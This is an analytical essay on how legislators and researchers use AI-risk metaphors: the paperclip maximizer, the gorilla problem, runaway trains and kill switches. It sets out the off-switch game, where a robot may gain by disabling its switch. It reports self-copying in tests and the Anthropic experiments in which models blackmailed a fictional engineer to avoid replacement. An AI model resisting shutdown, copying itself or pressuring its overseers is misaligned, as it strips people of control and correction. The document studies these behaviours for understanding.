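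Russell told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that language models were a piece of the puzzle but lacked long-term planning, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. Companies were soon working on adding it. In September 2024 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that developers could turn a chatbot into an agent with a little extra software, and called the results "pretty basic" (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). She also described an industry ambition to build an AI that receives something like $100,000 and returns later with a million. That goal has the same form as Bostrom's million paperclips. Agents now work through long tasks with little supervision, so a lack of planning is no longer a strong reason to think language models are harmless.

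Yufei He and colleagues looked for instrumental goals directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). In some of their tests, a language model asked to make money also tried to copy itself, which nobody had requested. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, but one might also expect it from a model trained on the internet, where stories about AIs that copy themselves are common. It is hard to tell from the tests whether the model is pursuing money or continuing a familiar plot.

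The argument probably applies to some AI systems more than others. It fits poorly with a chatbot that answers questions, but fits better as developers reward systems for reaching a measurable result over weeks of independent work. The proof by Marklund and colleagues concerns the far end of that range.

### Paperclips in the press and in the legislature

Journalists like the story of the paperclip maximizer. When Michael Cohen told MPs in January 2023 about a dog that finds the treat cupboard, The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* reported his example and then added the paperclip maximizer. The story is also the basis of a popular browser game, *Universal Paperclips* (2017), in which the player is the AI.

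Hansard shows that no speaker mentioned the paperclip maximizer in the House of Lords on 22 March 2024, at the second reading of a bill to regulate AI. Nor did anyone mention it in the statements or questions at a hearing of Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024, transcribed by Miller (2024) in *Joint Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth*. It was also absent from the opening statements and first round of questions at the Senate hearing where Toner testified on 17 September 2024.

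Three records are far too few to show that the story is rare in either legislature. The June hearing is especially weak evidence, since its subject was economic growth and better government. The September hearing is stronger evidence because one witness, William Saunders, had worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment team and had good reason to use the story. He instead described a problem close to the training accident in literal terms, without mentioning paperclips. He told senators that trainers reward AI systems for appearing to do the right thing, and that this would not be enough for systems able to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until deployment.

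The machines that legislators did mention came from films. Lord Empey reminded peers that everyone had seen the *Terminator* films and said the idea was no longer so far-fetched, but he went on to ask about hacking, a form of misuse. Lord Ranger listed HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet from *The Terminator*, then said his own worry was a few organisations controlling the technology. In the June hearing, Representative David Schweikert, who was trying to interest his colleagues in medical AI, complained that they "instantly think of a Terminator movie".

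The Earl of Erroll came closest to describing the alignment problem in the Lords debate, and he did so without using a story. He said that artificial general intelligence might aim to control people or their environment, and that when a system trains itself "you do not know what it has learned". He concluded that the law should regulate outcomes because nobody could regulate the method. Understanding Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip maximizer might have led a peer to the same view, but Erroll gave no sign of having it in mind.

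The MP for Boston and Skegness told the Commons a similar story, according to Parallel Parliament, about a drone that scored points for destroying targets. When its human controller told it not to attack, it decided that the logical thing was to kill him. The story illustrates instrumental convergence, since the drone's only reason to kill the controller is that he keeps it from scoring points. The MP qualified the story with "it was claimed". The US Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel who had told the story said it was a thought experiment.

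By June 2025 members of Congress could also cite a real experiment. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Neal Dunn asked at a House hearing that month about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. A witness who can cite what a model did in a test has less need of an imaginary paperclip factory. Fiction evidently still had some appeal, since Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* at the same hearing.

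### No malice, and no reason to build it

The paperclip maximizer corrects the impression, encouraged by the films, that an AI must be hostile to be dangerous. Skynet attacks people because it regards them as enemies, whereas the paperclip maximizer has no enemies and would treat a forest, a hospital and a parked car alike as raw material. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, the point of the story is that an AI could destroy humanity even if competent people had designed it without malice.

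In a Lords debate in late 2024, one peer warned that AI systems might pursue goals of their own "such as eliminating or enslaving" the human race, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. He treated the destruction of humanity as the AI's goal, whereas in Bostrom's paperclip story it is a side effect. Testing Bostrom's AI for hostility towards people would therefore reveal none.

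Senator Blumenthal made a smaller slip in the July 2023 hearing, published by GovInfo, when he spoke of a device that is "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". He qualified the claim with "in effect", but a listener could still easily conclude that the remedy is to forbid such programming. According to the instrumental convergence argument, there would be no such programming, because the resistance would follow from whatever else the system was trying to do.

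The story is much less useful for explaining how a disaster would come about. According to LessWrong, its tellers chose paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal stirs no feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. That choice makes sense in a philosophical example. If Bostrom had written about a cancer cure, readers might have argued about whether the cure justified the harm. But the choice also removes everyone a legislator might want to question. We never learn who ordered the system, what they hoped to earn from it, whether anyone inspected it, or why nobody intervened early. Pinker's complaint about foolish designers is persuasive mostly because of these omissions.

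The witnesses of September 2024 offered some explanation of how such a system might be released. Saunders said that OpenAI would often promise customers a release date and then decide how much safety work to do. Toner described how Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Neither case involved a machine with goals of its own, but both suggest that a deadline alone could lead a competent company to release a system before anyone had checked what it had learned to pursue.

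## The gorilla problem: a species that lost control to a cleverer one

The paperclip story assumes that a superintelligent machine could overpower everyone who tried to stop it. The gorilla problem is an argument for that assumption. Stuart Russell named it in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces. About ten million years ago, he wrote, the ancestors of modern gorillas "accidentally" created the lineage that led to humans, and he asked how the gorillas feel about that now. People decide how much forest gorillas keep and whether anyone may shoot them, and gorillas have no say. Russell's problem is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

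In *If We Succeed*, Russell set out the reasoning without the gorillas:

1. Humans have power over other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI systems with superhuman intelligence.
3. So people face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves.

He defined power as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". He concluded only that people face a problem, and left open whether they can solve it. His argument relies on an unstated premise, that whatever gave humans power over gorillas would give AI power over humans. Most of the objections are to that premise.

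Having to keep control forever makes the problem much harder. If the chance of losing control were 1% every year, people would have only about a 37% chance of keeping it for a century. If the risk started at 1% and halved each year, the yearly risks would add up to less than 2%, and people would probably keep control indefinitely. So the yearly risk has to start small and keep shrinking, even as the systems presumably keep improving.

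### Turing's warning

Russell traces the argument to the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control". He was speaking on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, so he was being provocative for a general audience. Russell's essay mistakenly describes the occasion as a lecture to a learned society in the city.

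In his statement to a Senate forum in December 2023, Russell wrote that Turing "viewed the problem as insoluble", which is stronger than anything in the lines he quoted. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) presents a more relaxed Turing, who thought the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote" and expected it, if it came at all, within the next thousand years. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, another BBC talk from 1951, Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but said people would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared the danger to pigs or rats overtaking us, which he said nobody worries about because they have shown so little sign of improving.

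### Did intelligence put humans in charge?

An unarmed person who meets a silverback gorilla in a forest has no power over it. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time gorillas had little to fear from us. Their survival came to depend on us after people had acquired rifles, roads, farms and mines, which nobody could have invented alone. On this view, human dominance comes from culture and cooperation as much as from individual intelligence.

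A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues supports this. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better on tests of learning from others and communicating with them. Adults would have beaten the chimpanzees at everything, but partly because of years of being taught, which depends on those same social skills.

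The usual reply is that intelligence is part of what makes culture possible. Gorillas also live in groups, but they have never accumulated enough knowledge to build a road. AI may also accumulate culture more easily than early humans did. Language models start from a large share of what people have written, and a developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Turing anticipated some of this when he said, between the two sentences that Russell quoted to senators, that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

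The objection still matters because it means an AI system would have to outdo organised humanity, including people helped by other AI systems, and would need to use banks, power stations and supply chains that people run. In his written testimony of July 2023, Russell pointed out that AI systems could already send email, buy goods and services, and hire people to do tasks. A legislature can do little about a model's intelligence, but it can restrict what an AI system may own, sign or operate.

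Gorillas also suit the argument because they are large, need a lot of forest, and breed slowly, with a female usually giving birth only once every four years or so. People are just as much cleverer than rats but have failed to get rid of them after centuries of trying, so greater intelligence evidently doesn't guarantee control over every less intelligent species. This is limited comfort because humans also breed slowly and need a lot of land, though there are eight billion of us and we live almost everywhere.

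### More intelligent at what?

Russell himself rejects the second premise's assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that AI could have more of. He wrote in 2022 that a single scale was "completely inapplicable" to AI, because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program is the other way round. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this unevenness "the jagged frontier" in the uncorrected transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' session of 17 December 2025, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*.

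Some critics go further and conclude that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answered that by the same reasoning "smarter than gorillas" would be meaningless too, and gorillas would have nothing to fear from us. This seems right. Humans still control what happens to chimpanzees, even though in a well-known Japanese experiment a young chimpanzee beat university students at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen.

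The reply still depends on a narrower premise, that the AI would be better than people at whatever confers power, such as planning, persuading, inventing and breaking into computers, though it could be hopeless at much else. Russell also accepts that there will be no single moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence". A law meant to take effect at that moment would therefore have no clear starting date.

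Legislators tend not to explain why an AI more intelligent than humans would be dangerous. Lord Fairfax used the word "obviously" in place of an explanation when he opened a Lords debate on 8 January 2026. He said that AI companies were creating "an entity that is more intelligent than humans, which is obviously extremely serious", according to Westminster Brief.

### What the gorillas never had

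The gorilla story leaves out several advantages that AI developers have. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, can test a system before releasing it, and can decide not to build it at all. The ancestors of gorillas did not design humans, choose what early humans learned or hold an off switch. They weren't even separate from us, since the same apes were also our ancestors.

Some of the advantages humans have over the gorillas in this analogy are smaller than they sound. Humans design AI systems, but "design" suggests that somebody chose each part for a reason. In his testimony, Russell described training as quintillions of small random adjustments to a model's parameters, which leave its internal workings a mystery even to its makers. Testing helps less if a system can tell it is being tested. An off switch helps only if somebody can reach it and is willing to use it. Lord Fairfax,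 citing the film *Ex Machina* as evidence, told peers that AI systems "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out".

The differences still make the gorilla story unusable as a forecast. Gorillas never had any control to lose, so nobody can use their history to estimate the chance that people will lose control. The story works better as a warning about where people might end up if they built something more powerful than themselves without using any of the advantages they now have. They can use most of those advantages only before they build it.

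### Power is not a goal

In the early 1980s there were about 250 mountain gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes of central Africa. Today over 1,000 live in the Virungas and in Bwindi, a forest in Uganda, because people decided to protect them with rangers, vets and expensive tourism. Hunting, mining and disease have meanwhile reduced other gorilla populations, in some places drastically. Humans have the same advantage in intelligence over all of these gorillas. The outcomes differed largely because of what people wanted and what they were willing to pay for.

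The gorilla problem therefore concerns power alone. If the argument succeeds, it shows that an AI system could achieve its goals despite human opposition, but not what those goals would be. The King Midas story addresses the choice of goal, since Bacchus's power is never in doubt and the harm comes from what Midas wished for. The catastrophe Russell has in mind requires both a bad goal and the power to pursue it, so neither story alone is enough to establish it. The council's complaints software had the wrong goal but almost no power, and a system that people could not override would do no harm if its goals exactly matched theirs.

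Losing control might matter even if the AI turned out to be kind. The mountain gorillas are doing well, but only as long as three governments and enough tourists continue to favour them. Russell made a similar point about people in an interview with LBC, saying that a humanity without control of its civilisation would have no say in its own survival. He said anyone who couldn't explain how to keep power over more powerful entities should "stop doing the research". His preferred answer is still to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to defer to them.

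### Squirrels and slow evolution

On 17 December 2025, Lord Murray of Blidworth asked at a session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights whether it was useful to focus on unknown risks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that the gap between the smartest humans and a superintelligent system would be like the gap "between squirrels and humans". A squirrel can't foresee a motorway, and Yampolskiy thought people would be just as unable to anticipate what a superintelligence could invent.

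His remedy was "never to create advanced superintelligence", because it would be "a replacement for humanity". That forecast is oddly confident, given that he had just compared his own foresight to a squirrel's. He could reply that the case for caution doesn't depend on a forecast, because nobody should take a gamble they can't understand. Later in the session he softened "never", saying that research could restart if people found a way to control such a system indefinitely.

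Lord Murray responded by asking how anyone could stop superintelligence from being developed, and did not mention the squirrel comparison. Yampolskiy admitted that no single tool would stop it. He suggested appealing to the self-interest of company leaders, banning development where governments have the power to, and steering companies towards narrow systems, such as those trained only on DNA data. He thought this would "at best" delay the problem.

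British squirrels also show that a species can be displaced without being outwitted. Victorian landowners released grey squirrels from North America as ornaments for their estates, and the greys have since replaced the native reds across most of England. The greys compete better for food and carry a virus that kills reds. An AI system might likewise displace people from jobs or institutions by being cheaper and more numerous, whether or not it is cleverer.

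The chair, Lord Alton, had opened the session by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who predicted that AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete". Hawking's comparison is about speed, while the gorilla and squirrel comparisons are about levels of ability. It suggests a more specific remedy than either, which is to control the use of AI to build better AI. But Hawking left out culture. People can pass a law or improve a lock without waiting for their genes to change, so the relevant contest is between self-improving machines and human institutions. Those institutions are slow too, but they change over years, while evolution takes many thousands.

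### Tiger cubs, mothers and a second species

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, compares AI to a tiger cub. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he said the cub's owner should worry unless they can be "very sure" that it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Unlike the gorilla comparison, this one presents AI as still growing and treats what it will want as important.

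People, however, are cleverer than tigers. Zoos can keep adult tigers safely because the tigers don't understand locks. Anyone who takes the comparison at face value might conclude that AI needs a strong cage, but a superintelligence would be cleverer than its keepers. Hinton partly corrected for this in a longer version quoted in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, where he called it "a tiger cub that can already blackmail you". He was referring to tests in which models threatened engineers to avoid being switched off, behaviour he thought they had picked up from text on the internet.

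Real tigers give little reason to hope that a better upbringing would solve a problem caused by a bad one. In 2003 a tiger badly mauled the entertainer Roy Horn on stage, though he had worked with it since it was a cub. AI developers have more influence than tiger trainers because they can change what a system learns from the beginning, but they can't yet reliably check what it has learned.

In August 2025 Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI. He said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. This is the best counterexample to the gorilla problem, because the baby has no power of its own and gets its way because of what the mother wants. But evolution took millions of years to produce that attachment, and nobody knows how to write it into a training objective. A mother also often overrules her baby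 for its own good, which is not what most legislators would mean by human control.

The "second species" argument, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), is a more complete version of Russell's. If AI systems surpass people at the tasks by which people control the world, and have goals that lead them to disobey, humanity could become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo counted the ability to coordinate complex societies as part of human power, so the objection about culture is weaker against his argument. He also made it a separate premise that the systems' goals would conflict with ours, which gives critics more to dispute.

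"Species" is misleading in other ways. It suggests a living population with shared interests, whereas AI systems belong to competing companies, and people can use one to check another. It also raises the question of consciousness. In the Lords on 29 January 2026, Lord Patel called humans "the only species that can think" and said that they had got where they are through "lying and deviousness" (Hansard, 2026). He said we fear machines because we are building them to do the same. He opposed a moratorium, favoured regulation and international cooperation, and thought that governing the technology would depend on "how we identify its consciousness". Russell had warned senators against this emphasis, writing that a chess program beats a human player by being more competent, and that nobody needs to ask whether it is aware of winning.

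### The missing gorilla

Nobody mentions a gorilla in Russell's written testimony of July 2023, in his statement to the Senate forum that December, in the committee session with Yampolskiy, or in the Lords debates of 8 and 29 January 2026. These five records can't show how common the comparison is in private briefings or in the hundreds of other hearings on AI. But all five deal with the loss of human control, and Russell wrote two of them. His July testimony also mentions an email from aliens and the regulation of sandwiches, so he can't have left the gorilla out for lack of space.

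In both documents Russell instead asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities" that would one day have more power than they do. He put much the same problem to readers of the Westminster magazine *The House* in *Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences*. He was blunter with members of the European Parliament, telling them that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", according to *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, by the campaign group PauseAI. One member, Ondřej Kolář, spoke of the need to regulate the pace of development.

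Lord Clement-Jones repeated the question on 29 January 2026, attributing to Russell the "control problem" of how to "maintain power over entities more powerful than us". Westminster Brief records a peer using almost the same words three weeks earlier. It doesn't name the speaker, but he had also signed a call for "red lines" on AI, so it was probably Clement-Jones again. The earlier speech also repeated Turing's warning. Both versions leave out the word "forever", which is the hardest part of the problem.

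Clement-Jones then applied the idea to the government's policy of regulating most AI where people use it, through each sector's existing regulator. He argued that this approach cannot work for a system "more intelligent than the regulator". His argument puts the regulator in the gorilla's position, and it led him to call for controls on how companies develop AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, restated the existing policy and said she could not speculate about further legislation.

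## Runaway trains, brakes and off switches

Machines smarter than people would be less dangerous if people could always stop them in time. Calling AI "runaway" suggests that people might not be able to, but the word has at least three meanings in discussions of AI. It can describe an industry that nobody can slow, AI that improves itself faster than people can respond, or a system that resists attempts to stop it.

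Members of the House of Lords described the problems these three metaphors stand for in a debate on 29 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath said that each AI company felt "compelled to move faster precisely because their competitors are doing the same". Lord Strasburger imagined a system redesigning itself "so rapidly that humans cannot intervene in time". He then described a system that protects itself from shutdown because it has learned that this helps it achieve its long-term goals.

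The remedies differ. Hunt's companies can stop, but each wants assurance that its rivals will stop too, which a treaty or a law might supply. A system that improves itself too quickly would need limits in place before it started. For a system that resists being stopped, people would need to change what it pursues or put the controls where it can't reach them. Slowing down would mostly give people more time to work out how to do that.

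### Trains, magnets and cliffs

Nobody mentioned a runaway train in that debate. The phrase is also missing from the Lords debate of 8 January 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights session of 17 December 2025 and Russell's written testimony to the Senate in July 2023. Four records are too few to show that the phrase is rare in Parliament or Congress, but all four deal with the loss of control, where one might expect it.

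In his testimony, Russell estimated the value of general-purpose AI at about 14 quadrillion dollars and compared this prize to "a gigantic magnet in the future, pulling us forward". The magnet describes a runaway industry better than a train does, because a train with its engine off eventually slows down, while the magnet pulls harder the closer people get. If Russell is right, stopping will be harder later than it is now.

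Lord Alton read to the Joint Committee on Human Rights Hawking's prediction that AI would "take off on its own", according to the uncorrected transcript. The prediction describes the self-improving kind of runaway.

Baroness Kidron briefly mentioned "runaway capability" in a speech on 8 January before turning to Britain's dependence on foreign technology companies. Later in the speech, published by Parallel Parliament, she said AI would evade control "because we have designed systems in which no one is responsible" and no one can see clearly or intervene in time, rather than by suddenly becoming clever.

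Lord Tarassenko used a different image on 29 January, when he told peers that some experts, such as Geoffrey Hinton, think we are much closer to the "cliff edge" of superintelligence than others do. A cliff edge conveys how near the danger is and that nobody can climb back up after falling. It also suggests that the ground is safe until the last step, which wasn't Tarassenko's view. He had just described five levels of AI, from a Google DeepMind paper, and wanted the government to consult on regulating the move from the first to the second, which sounds more like a slope. He also thought a moratorium would be unenforceable.

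### What a brake can do

The train metaphor is good for showing how long it takes to stop. A train that slows by one metre per second every second needs 450 metres to stop from 30 metres per second and four times that distance, 1,800 metres, from 60. Legislatures also take time to act. Lord Clement-Jones complained on 29 January that the government had promised binding regulation in July 2024 and had since produced neither a consultation nor a draft bill. If some ability of AI systems doubled every six months, it would have grown eightfold in those 18 months.

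A runaway train has momentum but no goals, so it won't switch the points to avoid a barrier or talk the guard out of pulling the brake. The natural remedy is a better brake, which engineers can test on an empty track and expect to work the same way later. The alignment problem includes AI systems that have a reason to keep their off switch from working, because almost any goal is harder to achieve after being switched off. If such a system shuts down during a test, that might show only that it had no reason to interfere at the time.

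Lord Goldsmith asked on 8 January whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, "as with nuclear power plants". Three weeks later Lord Markham called for research into "whether we can put kill switches into these things", and said Britain should offer any that worked to the rest of the world. Goldsmith's version would cut off the electricity, so it doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation. But unlike a reactor, an AI might copy itself to another site before operators shut it down.

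Russell's 2023 proposal to the Senate covered that possibility. Under his "termination obligation", providers would need a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system and any copies it had made. They would have to use it under certain conditions, such as when they detected the system replicating itself. This is more specific than a call for a kill switch because it covers copies and gives an example of when to act. The proposal still treats resistance as something to overcome, and Russell warned in the same document that more intelligent systems could "preempt human interference". In some of his technical work, he has studied whether a machine could have a reason not to resist such interference.

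### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, studied this question with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action that might help or harm a person. It can go ahead, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off; or propose the action and let the person decide. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

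Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its operator with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she knows which but the robot doesn't. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to her, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is therefore better than going ahead by 4, which is the expected harm she prevents.

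A robot that is certain the payoff is +10 gets 10 whether or not it defers to the person, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the person might press the switch by mistake, the robot does better to disable the switch. The table shows how the robot's incentive to defer changes with its confidence, first when the person never makes a mistake and then when the person chooses wrongly 5% of the time.

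| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Go ahead | Defer to a person who is never wrong | Defer to a person who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With these payoffs, a robot that estimates the action is probably good should defer only if the person is wrong less often than its own estimated chance of being wrong. At 99% confidence, it should ignore somebody who makes a mistake one time in 20. Sometimes people would want this, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. But a robot that was wrongly confident would ignore competent adults too.

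The robot also has to treat the switch as a source of information. If the person pressed it at random half the time, regardless of the action's value, deferring would be worth 1 in the original example and going ahead would still be worth 2. The robot would then have the same reason to guard against her as against lightning. Machines with fixed goals are in this position because they can't learn from a person's use of the switch that their goal is wrong.

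Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want would always defer to them and have no useful action to propose. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, too much uncertainty made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

The reassuring result depends on the assumptions that the person knows what the action is worth to her and chooses accordingly, that the robot shares her interests, that asking her has no downside, and that they play the game only once. It also depends on her decision being the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Researchers have since examined what happens when some of these assumptions fail.

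*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell again co-wrote, lets the AI know things that the person doesn't. In the paper's example, an AI has some code that will delete files. The person knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth +5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes.

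If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to approve the code only when she has the new system, for an average payoff of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the AI runs old code without asking and consults her only about new code. So even though the AI is fully helpful and the person fully rational, the best arrangement is for the AI to bypass her half the time. Letting the AI tell her everything it knows would solve this, because she could then make every decision herself. But Garber and colleagues show that an AI that can communicate only a limited amount may defer less than one that can't communicate. A law requiring AI systems to explain themselves therefore might not make them easier to stop.

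Even a well-informed person may be hard to understand. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking her first is worth 40.5, so Rob should ask. But if Rob might mishear a yes as a no, an error rate of little more than 1% would make it better not to ask. Neth adds that a machine designed to be especially careful about worst cases might avoid information altogether, in case it is misleading.

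Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference is "hostage to the information architecture", meaning that it depends on who can learn what from whom.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), by the researcher Ryan Carey, raises the objection that matters most for legislation. People want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, but the robot in the game leaves the switch alone only if its programmers have correctly described its uncertainty and what it should learn from people's choices. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains large errors. This is much closer to an ordinary emergency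 brake. But he also requires that the system have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, so the original problem of keeping a system from resisting shutdown remains.

Adding a shutdown button to a machine with other goals is hard too. *The Shutdown Problem* proves that agents that satisfy a few harmless-looking conditions will, in many situations, either try to stop people from pressing the button or try to get it pressed, even if they have to give something up to do it. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Companies are trying to build this patience into agents that can work on one task for weeks.

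These results are about idealised agents. Neth notes that nothing in the architecture behind today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so we can't use the results to predict what a chatbot would do if somebody tried to replace it. People have looked to experiments to find out.

### The blackmail experiments

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had threatened an engineer in a test. According to Fortune (2025), researchers put the model inside a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. They also encouraged it to think about the long-term consequences of its responses, and left it only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail.

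*New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 84% of the time in a test. Anthropic then ran a similar test on models from several companies. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates between 65% and 96% for leading models when they faced both replacement and a conflict over their goals.

Those percentages measure how often models blackmailed somebody in this story, not how often a model would do it in ordinary use. Anthropic described such behaviour as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more frequent than in earlier models (quoted in IBTimes UK, *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test*). The percentages and Anthropic's description can both be true, because the researchers had closed off most of the alternatives to blackmail. An employee in a real office could complain to a manager, ask for a delay or do nothing.

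The scenario also reads like fiction. Anyone who learns of a planned replacement and a secret affair in the same few emails can guess what comes next, and a model trained on human writing might predict it too. The Next Web (2026) replies that the engineer is no better off if the model was only imitating self-preservation. The harm is the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. Developers might be able to train a model not to imitate such plots, but if the threat followed from having any goal at all, it would probably recur when the model was given a new one.

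*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own follow-up, reports evidence for imitation. When the company trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools to act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude therefore took the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do, an expectation it had most likely learned from science fiction. In a related sabotage test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

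They then tried to change the behaviour. Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The size of that drop suggests that having a goal doesn't inevitably lead a model to resist replacement.

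The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. The later models' scores are better evidence of improvement than Haiku 4.5's, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test and did not train the later models this way. The older Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training as Haiku 4.5 and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues say it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. They warn that training a model on the test can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models from several companies still misbehaved in other simulated workplaces.

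### How peers described the experiments

Goldsmith told the Lords on 8 January 2026 that people had already had "a glimpse of what losing control looks like". For example, he said, an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail its managing engineer when told it would be shut down. He said this was an experiment, but did not mention that the engineer was fictional or that the researchers had left the model few options.

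The qualifications were weaker three weeks later. The Bishop of Hereford spoke of "early experimental examples of super AI" that had threatened their programmers with blackmail. The model, Claude Opus 4, was an ordinary commercial product that nobody had claimed was superintelligent. Later in the debate, Markham referred to examples "where AI has taken to blackmail in the case of self-preservation". He did not mention the experiment, and a listener could easily have thought that AI systems were blackmailing people at work.

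None of them could have known about Anthropic's explanation, which came out that May, and speakers in the second debate had only about four minutes each. But press reports had described the artificial set-up since 2025, and a sentence on it would have been worth the time because it affects which remedy makes sense.

The Bishop then asked for a moratorium until developers could build in virtues such as wisdom and love, with "the protections to shut them down safely", and Markham turned to kill switches. But the model in the test put pressure on the person who was going to replace it and never touched a switch. Even a perfectly reliable kill switch would have had the same weakness, because somebody has to decide to use it. Requiring two people to approve a system's continued operation, or keeping the system out of their private emails, would address what happened in the test more directly.

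### Machines in films

Lord Fairfax cited the film *Ex Machina* on 8 January when discussing pulling the plug. In the film, a robot called Ava escapes mainly by persuading a young programmer that she cares about him, so that he reprograms the locks. Her manipulation of him is closer to the blackmail test than to pulling a plug, and it would have made a better warning than the one Fairfax gave.

In his Senate testimony, Russell blamed three films, *Ex Machina*, *Terminator* and a *Mission: Impossible* sequel, for the idea that the main problem is machines unexpectedly becoming conscious, rather than their competence. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet starts a nuclear war after it becomes self-aware and its panicked operators try to pull the plug, which is exactly the sequence he objected to. A legislator who took this literally might ask companies to watch for signs of consciousness. But the robot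 in the off-switch game has a reason to disable its switch whenever it is overconfident, whether or not it is conscious.

HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better illustration. When two astronauts plan to disconnect it, HAL kills one of them and three hibernating crew members, and tells the other that the mission is too important to let him jeopardize it. The film leaves open whether HAL has feelings, but a machine without feelings could resist disconnection for the same reason.

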